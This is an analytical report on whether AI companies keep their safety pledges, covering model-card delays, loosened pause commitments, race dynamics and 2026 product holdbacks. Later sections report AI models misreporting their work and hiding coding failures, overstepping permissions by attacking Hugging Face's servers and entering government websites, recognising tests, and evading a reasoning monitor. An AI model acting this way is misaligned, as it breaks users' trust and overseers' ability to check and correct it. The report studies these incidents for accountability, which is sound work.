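| Company | White House commitments met, to end of 2024 | Transparency Index 2025, out of 100 | Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 35 | C |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 46 | C+ |
| Google | 76.7% | 41 | C (Google DeepMind) |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | declined | not rated |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 39 | not rated |
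| Meta | 66.7% | 31 | D+ |
| Apple | 13.3% | declined | not rated |
| xAI | did not sign | 14 | F |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than Meta in all three studies, and xAI did badly in both that covered it. This agreement makes the rankings hard to dismiss as one group's opinions. The results for Apple and Microsoft are the least certain because only the White House study covered them, and its evidence is now almost two years old.

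### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

Yes-or-no indicators can also miss a promise that a company keeps late. Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 is a well-documented case. A model card is most useful on the day a model comes out, when customers are deciding whether to rely on it and outside researchers are deciding what to test. Google published this one three weeks later:

- 25 March 2025: Google releases the model to developers and paying subscribers and labels it experimental.
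- 29 March: Google opens it to people who use the Gemini app for free.
- 3 April: TechCrunch reports that the model still has no card and publishes Google's explanation.
- 16 April: Google publishes a six-page model card.
- 17 June: Google declares the model generally available and publishes a longer technical report.
- 29 August: Sixty British parliamentarians accuse Google of breaking its safety commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI.

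Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card because the release was experimental. She said Google used such limited releases to collect feedback and improve a model before its full launch. She also said Google had already tested the model for safety and planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published the card two months before that happened.

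The experimental label would be a fairly good reason to delay a model card during a test with a few thousand volunteers, but it is a much weaker one for a model that Google had offered to every user of a free app within four days. Google had also announced the model as its most intelligent yet and published scores showing it ahead of its rivals, so it evidently considered the model finished enough to advertise. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already generally available, had no card then either, so the experimental label cannot have been the only reason for the delays.

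Whether Google broke a promise depends on which commitment you read. At the White House, it had agreed to publish reports on all significant new public releases of models covered by the commitments. A release to anyone with the app is public in the ordinary sense, but the text sets no deadline for the report. At Seoul, Google had promised to be open about how it assesses severe risks and to explain what part outsiders play, also without a deadline. Google told Time magazine that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5.

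Google arguably kept the promise, but late and, at first, poorly. The April card gave few details of safety tests and did not mention Google's own frontier safety framework. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, called the card sparse. The commitments themselves have a bigger weakness. If a company must publish only once it stops calling a product experimental, it can choose its own deadline. Google had also called Bard an experiment.

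The White House study would not have recorded the delay even if it had covered 2025, because a card earns the same point on the first day as on the twenty-second. The Transparency Index has a stricter indicator, which a company passes only if it evaluated its model's risks before release and published the results at release. Only four of the 13 companies passed: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google, scored on Gemini 2.5, did not. On the matching indicator for the model's abilities, 12 of the 13 passed, so companies can clearly publish test results on launch day when the results help to sell the product.

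Like Google, OpenAI and xAI released models in 2025 without a model card at launch. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without one, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card about six weeks later.

### Model cards in 2026

Model cards have since become more common, and some are very long. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a set of trading cards based on these documents, covers 28 models from nine developers, dated between April 2025 and September 2026. Sixteen are from OpenAI and Anthropic, three from Meta, two from Google and one from xAI. The set lists the documentation for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 28,000 words, whereas Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long.

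It is harder to say how promptly companies publish model cards. The collection dates its entries only by month, which is too coarse to show a three-week delay, and because it is built from model cards, it leaves out any model that never had one. Nobody seems to keep a regular public count of the days between a model's release and its documentation. Google has shown that it can publish a card at launch, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

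A delay like the one in 2025 would now be riskier for the company. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day they deploy it. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. That exemption might cover a small trial, but a company would struggle to apply it to a free app with hundreds of millions of users.

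## What happens to a safety pledge when rivals move ahead?

A company can also rewrite a promise before anyone learns whether it would have kept it. In 2025 and 2026 several large AI companies loosened their most demanding promises, often on the grounds that rivals might be less careful. Most of these were pause pledges, which commit a company to stop developing or releasing models if they reach set danger levels without adequate safeguards. Google also dropped a promise not to build weapons.

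### How competition can make caution expensive

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be, and more care slows it down. The less careful the winning team is, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. The danger grows as more teams join and as each team becomes more afraid of a rival winning. It also grows when teams know how capable the others are, perhaps because a team with a rival close behind knows it could lose by being more careful.

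Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies might all prefer a world in which everyone takes care, but that each can gain by taking a little less care than the rest. They thought cooperation would be easier if companies trusted each other, if being first brought little advantage, and if an accident at one company would hurt them all.

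In a simple example, two companies, A and B, compete for a market worth 100. They split it equally if both ship a product now or both wait. If only one ships now, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Shipping now also has an expected cost, c, which covers the lawsuits, withdrawn products and lost customers that a rushed launch might bring.

| | B ships now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A ships now | A gets 50 − c, B gets 50 − c | A gets 80 − c, B gets 20 |
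| A waits | A gets 20, B gets 80 − c | A gets 50, B gets 50 |

If company B ships, company A gets 50 − c by shipping and 20 by waiting. If B waits, A gets 80 − c by shipping and 50 by waiting. Either way, A gains 30 − c by shipping, so it should ship whenever c is below 30, and so should B. At c = 20, both ship and get 30 each, although they would have had 50 each if both had waited. At c = 40, both wait and get 50 each.

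The figure of 30 depends entirely on how much a company gains by being first. If a lone early product won 55 percent of the market instead of 80, shipping would be worthwhile only when c was below 5. In practice, the gain from being first varies a lot. Bing Chat reached the public before Google's Bard but gained Microsoft very little in search, while ChatGPT still had far more users than most rivals three years after its launch.

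The cost c includes only the harm the company bears. Suppose a rushed launch would cause expected harm of 60, but users would bear 40 of it. The company counts only the remaining 20 and launches. Legal liability could raise c by making the company pay for more of the harm.

The example is also too gloomy. It treats the market as fixed, so the race produces nothing of value, but people can benefit from getting a useful assistant earlier. Waiting may also hurt a company less than its executives fear. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of a delay.

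Companies that expect to face the same choice repeatedly have more reason to wait. At c = 20, a company that ships while its rival waits gets 60 instead of 50 in that round. If the rival then stops waiting too, the company loses 20 in every later round. These losses outweigh the gain as long as the chance of another round is always above one in three. But a company has less reason to wait if it believes the next model could decide the race for good, which is close to what Armstrong and his co-authors assumed.

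The cost can also depend on what the rival does. A company that ships a faulty product alone takes all the blame, whereas two that ship together share it. Suppose c is 40 for a company that ships alone and 20 for each if both ship. Each company should then wait if it expects the other to wait, and ship if it expects the other to ship. A credible promise to wait could therefore change the outcome, even with no penalty for breaking it.

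### Anthropic's pledge before and after February 2026

Anthropic made the best-known pause pledge in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy covered only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) described as large-scale devastation directly caused by a model. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reprinted the original sentence, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. The promise required little of the company at first. Anthropic noted in an early text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that its commitments mainly concerned future models and did not alter current uses of Claude, its AI assistant.

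By May 2025 the wording was more precise. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined levels of protection. The third, ASL-3, was meant to stop criminals and most other non-government attackers from stealing a model. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed this protection, Anthropic promised, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

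Even this pledge had an exception for competition. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did, it would also admit how high the overall risk was and press the American government to regulate.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made competition central. In the introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promised to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which it defined for now as one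 that could double the pace of AI progress:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every competitor is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good overall.

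If a competitor merely has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company felt it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. It added that governments had moved slowly and that some of the protections it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to provide, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

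The last reason is the strongest, because a company gains nothing by promising what it cannot do. The first is weaker, because uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is a reason for more caution, and Anthropic says it did apply the safeguards in such cases. The company also conceded that it had put its ASL-3 protections in place alone and at reasonable cost. It loosened the pledge before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and keeping up. Anthropic described a world in which careful developers pause and careless ones race ahead, but said that "this situation has not yet arisen".

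Anthropic's 2025 promise to pause was already conditional. Under a footnote, it held unless Anthropic found that a rival had gone ahead without equivalent safeguards. Since 2026 a promise to delay has applied only if Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads or strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Anthropic is therefore no longer committed to holding back when it is unsure about its competitors, which is the normal case because companies closely guard information about unreleased models.

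The new version also turned some requirements into recommendations. In 2025 Anthropic said that a model able to speed up AI development dramatically would need, at minimum, security against thieves working for governments. Version 3.0 describes this level of security as something the whole industry should probably have. Anthropic itself planned at that point to pursue ambitious security research, keep thorough records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish the results.

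In exchange, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a published list of safety goals. It described the goals as targets it would publicly grade itself on, not hard commitments.

### The equivalents at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI made a similar change ten months before Anthropic. Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". The score measured the danger that remained after OpenAI added safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

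OpenAI set conditions for adjusting its safeguards in response to a rival. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, and then say publicly that it was making an adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This policy is closer to Anthropic's 2025 footnote than to its 2026 rules, because OpenAI's normal requirements stay in force until OpenAI shows that a rival has gone further. The public statement is the most useful condition, since an outsider could check whether OpenAI had made one.

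OpenAI's promise to keep stricter safeguards than a careless rival is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI could greatly reduce its safeguards and still be stricter than a rival that has almost none. The condition on overall risk is meant to prevent this, but its effect depends on whether OpenAI counts only the risk it adds or the total added by all companies. Suppose one careless release creates a 1 percent chance of catastrophe a year, and each further release adds 0.3 percentage points. Five other companies could each call their own addition small, while together they raised the risk to 2.5 percent.

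Google DeepMind's pledge is the vaguest. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, the company said it would put development or deployment on hold, or take additional measures, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. Because it could choose additional measures instead, it never firmly promised to pause. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It did not say how many others had to adopt them, who would judge this, or whether it would tell the public if it stopped following its own protocols.

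Meta's definition of danger depends partly on what its rivals have released. In its February 2025 framework, Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes it listed if it could not reduce the risk enough. A model cannot uniquely enable an attack that a rival's product already makes possible, so Meta could classify the same model as less dangerous because a competitor had released something similar first. There is some logic to this, since holding back a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is freely available, but it also rewards companies for taking a risk after a competitor has.

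All four companies had made a firmer promise at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories agreed, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The promise made no exception for rivals' behaviour, but it let each company set its own thresholds. A company that measures risk relative to its competitors can therefore move its threshold without openly breaking the promise.

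### Google's pledge on weapons

On 4 February 2025, the day it published the revised safety framework, Google removed its 2018 pledge not to pursue "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose" was to injure people, or surveillance that violated international norms. It now promises instead to use "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

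James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the new principles in a blog post. They pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Anthropic later made the same kind of argument about companies rather than countries.

Commercial pressure explains part of the change, but direct revenue was probably a small factor. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and $200 million is less than 0.1% of Alphabet's annual revenue. Google had also found military work it could do under the old pledge. In 2022 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won places on a Pentagon cloud programme worth up to $9 billion in total.

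Google had given up more to keep the pledge in 2018. It adopted the pledge after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, in which its software helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. That October, it withdrew from bidding for a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because the work might conflict with the new principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might have lost the bid anyway.

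By 2025 both the politics and the competition had changed. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024. Meta opened its models to American defence agencies that November, and Anthropic began offering Claude to them through Palantir. Employees had also lost influence at Google, which dismissed about 50 people in April 2024 after protests over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google was therefore following its rivals, and it wanted to be a trusted supplier to the American government. The pledge had few powerful defenders left inside the company.

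The Future of Life Institute describes this as an industry-wide reversal, in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved from banning military applications to seeking defence partnerships. However, the institute notes in its full report that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and gave up the contract, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. So commercial and political pressure made Google's decision easier but not inevitable. Google could have kept a narrower promise, such as a ban on weapons that choose their own targets.

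### Would stopping alone do any good?

The companies mainly argue that a careful developer that stops alone hands the lead to less careful ones. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. This could well be true. A company that falls far behind can no longer study the most capable models, and governments may stop asking for its advice.

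But the argument depends on the company being more careful than whoever would replace it, and any company can believe that about itself. It also assumes that rivals would keep going at the same speed. A pause by a leading company might take some pressure off the others, and it could also show governments that the danger is real. Anthropic once hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade others to act.

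A pause can also be short. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead could stop for six weeks and still be first, with about half of its lead left. The argument against stopping alone is much stronger for a company that is level with or behind its rivals, or for a pause with no end date.

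Anthropic's commercial interests make its argument harder to judge. In September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but doubted that the industry should police itself. A company can sincerely believe that its success is good for safety, but this belief supports the same decision as the wish to make money, so outsiders can't tell from the decision alone which of them mattered.

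Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's Safety Index disagreed with the companies. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause, called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The index recommends that Anthropic and Google DeepMind restore their commitments, but makes no such recommendation to OpenAI or Meta.

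One of the reviewers, Stuart Russell, went further and said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This is harsher than what Anthropic wrote, but it has some basis. In version 3.0, Anthropic accepted that it might go ahead with models that posed significant risks in absolute terms if it judged that they added relatively little to the risk from other developers' systems.

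The complaint about changing the terms of a pledge is strongest on timing. A pause pledge has value because the company makes it before knowing what it will have to give up to keep it. If the company can revise the pledge once that becomes clear, the pledge is little more than a statement of current intentions. One critic recalled that Anthropic employees had presented the policy as an explicit commitment and encouraged outsiders to hold the company to it.

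From the start, Anthropic had also reserved the right to change its policy. It pointed out that it could have pretended to keep its promise by defining the protections for its most capable models so loosely that they were easy to meet. Admitting openly that it would not keep the promise was better than that.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone involved in developing responsible scaling policies, argues that such policies can be useful without being ironclad. If companies widely adopt a safeguard, lawmakers can treat it as a minimum for regulation. There is evidence for this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish something similar. But this argument supports frameworks in general and does not show that a promise to pause can survive competition.

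By the summer of 2026, executives themselves were calling for restraint. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three wanted rivals in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify. None promised to stop first, or said what would start or end a pause or who would decide.

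In September, only seven months after his company had loosened its pledge, Amodei (2026) made a more urgent case in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Loosening the pledge and calling for a slowdown are compatible if one believes that everyone should slow down but nobody should stop alone. In November he called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely.

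Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied that keeping the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore favours pausing as soon as possible and then trying hard to negotiate an international agreement. Lifland and Amodei both see the problem as one of coordination, but they disagree about how long safety research will take and whether pausing first would help persuade China to negotiate or waste America's lead.

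### Can a conditional pledge still constrain anyone?

In principle, a conditional pledge can do better than an unconditional one. If c = 20 and company A promises to wait whatever happens, company B ships and gets 60, while A gets 20. If both instead promise to wait as long as the other does, and both keep their word, each gets 50. The condition protects A from being exploited, which should make it more willing to promise.

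There still have to be consequences for breaking the promise. If B waits, A can gain 10 by breaking its word and shipping, so the harm to A from lost trust, lost staff or legal penalties has to exceed 10. A also has to be able to see whether B is waiting. Finally, one company has to start waiting first, because if each will wait only once it has strong evidence that the other is waiting, both can ship forever without breaking a promise.

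Anthropic's two conditions for delay are hard to meet in practice. If companies are only a few months apart, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The other condition requires every relevant competitor to be careful, so a single careless company with a capable enough model releases Anthropic from this commitment. If there are five relevant competitors, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of being able to make a strong safety case, the chance that all five can is about 17 percent.

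In November 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based this conclusion on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

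Anthropic intends this threshold to match its definition of a highly capable model, so its promises about competitors may apply now or soon. Under the 2025 policy, a model that dramatically accelerated AI development would have needed much stronger security before Anthropic trained or deployed it, unless the company invoked the footnote about rivals. Under the current policy, Anthropic has to delay only if it is clearly ahead or all its competitors are careful, and neither seems likely at the moment. The training delay it announced that month for its next model therefore looks more like a choice than a requirement of its pledge.

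Anthropic has always been free to pause. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could do so in any circumstances it thought appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its commitments do not cover. This may reassure people who trust the company's leaders, but it doesn't give anyone else a way to object if those leaders consider pausing and decide against it.

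Anthropic's approval rules may constrain it more than its promises to delay, because an executive who wants to use rivals as an excuse has to convince more people and leave a written record. Normally, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy approve a Risk Report and decide whether to proceed. If the argument for proceeding relies heavily on the risks that other companies already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the report. Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

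Anthropic has strengthened parts of this process since February. In April it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. But the board still only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, and Anthropic issued five versions between February and July. The July version narrowed the threshold for AI research, so that AI tools would not count as crossing it if overall progress was steady or slowing. This change could have let Anthropic go longer without meeting the threshold, although the company declared four months later that it had met it.

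The pledges at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta would be easier to enforce if each company had to prove a rival's carelessness to someone outside the company before loosening its own safeguards. OpenAI's clause comes closest to this because it requires confirmation and a public statement. But OpenAI would do the confirming itself, and it would have the most to gain from finding that a rival had behaved badly.

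## When have companies held a product back?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back very capable models without waiting for their rivals to do the same. Microsoft and Apple had earlier postponed or suspended AI features that they had already advertised. Companies do not always put speed first, but a delay is good evidence of caution only if the company was worried about harm. The product may instead not have worked, or the company may have feared a lawsuit, a regulator or bad publicity.

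### OpenAI's training pause in summer 2026

After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of the training for its next model, Astra. OpenAI wrote in September that it had used the time to isolate its training systems, expand monitoring and raise its standards for how models must behave. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls, but held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted the largest on 28 August.

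Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called OpenAI's delay of Astra possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns. The delay was fairly short. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to selected organisations and soon after to paying ChatGPT users. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' release pace, though the pause can explain only part of that.

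OpenAI also accepted some inconvenience to users, warning that the new monitoring might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

There is some evidence that the work done during the delay helped. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation its models had been running when they attacked Hugging Face. It added "honeypots", or tempting targets, to see whether a model would break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without production safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test after the attack and ran it itself, so the result mostly shows that Astra was unlikely to repeat a known failure.

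Safety is the most convincing explanation for this pause, because OpenAI stopped the activity that had gone wrong and changed how it was done. OpenAI also had strong selfish reasons to pause, since a second attack on another company's servers would have been very hard to defend in court or to customers, and its own framework required a halt at the Critical level.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause". He wanted governments to stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems, which went much further than anything OpenAI had set out to do.

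### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved model it had planned to release in October. According to the Wall Street Journal story that broke the news, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing.

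Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. It had also become worse at asking permission before going ahead with tasks, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI calls this second problem one of "scope authorization".

Press reports differed on whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or delayed it. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, pointed out that it could still come out later. OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Customers therefore got a better flagship model roughly two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due sometime in October.

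Jain explained the decision publicly, but under OpenAI's rules the chief executive or someone he designates would have had the final say. The most visible downside for OpenAI was having no new flagship model to show at its annual developer conference the next day.

OpenAI continued its other launches. Its *Deployment safety* page lists system cards (long model cards) for October updates to two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October, covers a model called GPT-6.1 Terra. Its contents list includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users, which cover problems close to those that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

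OpenAI may also have given up less than it seemed to. The LessWrong essay *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argued that if OpenAI could train most of GPT-6.1 within a week, pauses in training would not mean very much. If that estimate is right, OpenAI lost relatively little by abandoning the model, since it could soon train another. A company that had spent a year on a model would find it much harder to abandon.

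### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI fixed some of the trouble in seven weeks, but apparently not all of it. The best guide is the system card for GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, went through in detail. Both withheld and released versions can be compared with GPT-6 Astra:

| Compared with GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within the task | Worse | Similar on most tests of work done as an agent |
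| Reporting its work honestly | Worse | More likely to leave out known obstacles |
| OpenAI's decision | Withheld, 28 September | Released, 17 November |

The problem with permission seems to have shrunk to roughly its earlier level, but the problem with honesty did not fully go away. In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's own tests had found the new model twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen noted that the headline did not name the comparison model, which was presumably GPT-6 Astra, as in the rest of the system card.

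GPT-6.2 Astra was also worse in some ways that Jain had not mentioned in September. It showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring. In some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning. OpenAI disclosed both findings and said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

Outside testing led to at least one correction before release. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, got access on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without its external filters rarely refused requests for help evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request in the test. Versions with the full production safeguards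 had refused throughout, so the fix mainly added a second layer of protection.

The standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed and GPT-6.2 Astra met is therefore unclear. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much less honest than GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra only slightly less. Or OpenAI may have decided that stronger monitoring made up for GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining dishonesty. OpenAI does not appear to have published GPT-6.1 Astra's scores or the score it needed for release, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model had improved enough or the company had become more willing to accept the problem.

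Early users had mixed experiences. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz called the model highly intelligent but poor at working out what users wanted, and said it often went beyond the task. Sam Altman conceded at the launch that OpenAI had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". These complaints resemble the fault OpenAI had given as a reason for withholding GPT-6.1, but they rest on one critic's reading of user feedback, which is weaker evidence than a controlled test.

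### Safety, quality or politics?

For an AI agent, safety and quality overlap. A model that hides a failed test or uses a service without permission can cause harm, and businesses would also complain that it was unreliable. OpenAI therefore did not have to choose between safety and quality when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision is weaker evidence of how the company would treat a dangerous model that people enjoyed using, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o that it released in 2025 and then withdrew.

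Political pressure was unusually high that week. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was expected at a White House event on AI the day after the announcement. Launching a model known to overstep its instructions would have been very awkward.

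The timing also produced good publicity, since OpenAI could present itself as careful just before its executives met the president. But publicity alone is a weak explanation, because the company also had to admit on the eve of its own conference that its newest model deceived users.

The test results were most likely the reason for the decision, and the events of that summer made them hard to overrule. By September OpenAI's leaders had seen what could happen when they dismissed employees' warnings about monitoring. OpenAI had also delayed a release for safety tests at a calmer time. In July 2025 it postponed its first open-weight language model since 2019, because nobody can recall such a model once people have downloaded it. Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model* quotes Aidan Clark, who oversaw the project, as calling the model's capabilities "phenomenal".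 OpenAI released the model that August.

The experts quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the September decision but drew different lessons from it:

- Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" but wanted independent oversight and a way to learn how such decisions are made. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a fault appeared may not remove its cause.
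- Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more sceptical. He said that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see", and asked for regulation led by governments.
- Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone was debating the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with unreliable brakes. He added that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

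Barez's warning about tests applies to GPT-6.2 Astra. Its scores on staying within a task recovered within seven weeks, but a model that increasingly recognises tests could score well on them without behaving as well outside them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided not to offer it to the general public. The model could find previously unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them. One flaw it found, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic started a programme called Project Glasswing, which gave access to about a dozen launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

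Anthropic gave up sales of the model to everyone except its partners and promised up to $100 million in free use. But it lost less than a company that withholds a model completely, because its partners included some of the largest buyers of AI in the world, and they could pay to continue once the free use ran out.

Two less flattering explanations are plausible. Mythos Preview was expensive to run, with a list price five times that of Anthropic's best public model, so Anthropic may not have had enough computing capacity to offer it widely. Anthropic may also have wanted the publicity that comes from announcing a model too dangerous to sell. OpenAI got a lot of attention this way in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

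The comparison with GPT-2 is limited because the danger from Mythos Preview was concrete. The model had produced working attacks on real software, and the software's maintainers could check them. A shortage of computing capacity would have made it easier to hold the model back, but it would not explain why Anthropic chose companies that defend important systems.

People without permission can still gain access to a restricted model. Bloomberg reported later in April that a small group of unauthorised users had reached the model through a contractor's access. Anthropic said it was investigating. Admitting more partners gives a company more accounts and contractors to secure.

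Anthropic kept the approach for later models. On 1 September it launched Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and reserved the related Mythos 5.1 for selected organisations, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). OpenAI similarly sold GPT-6 Astra widely but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to trusted testers. Restricting only the most dangerous abilities lets a company earn money from the rest, so it conflicts much less with commercial pressure than not releasing the model at all.

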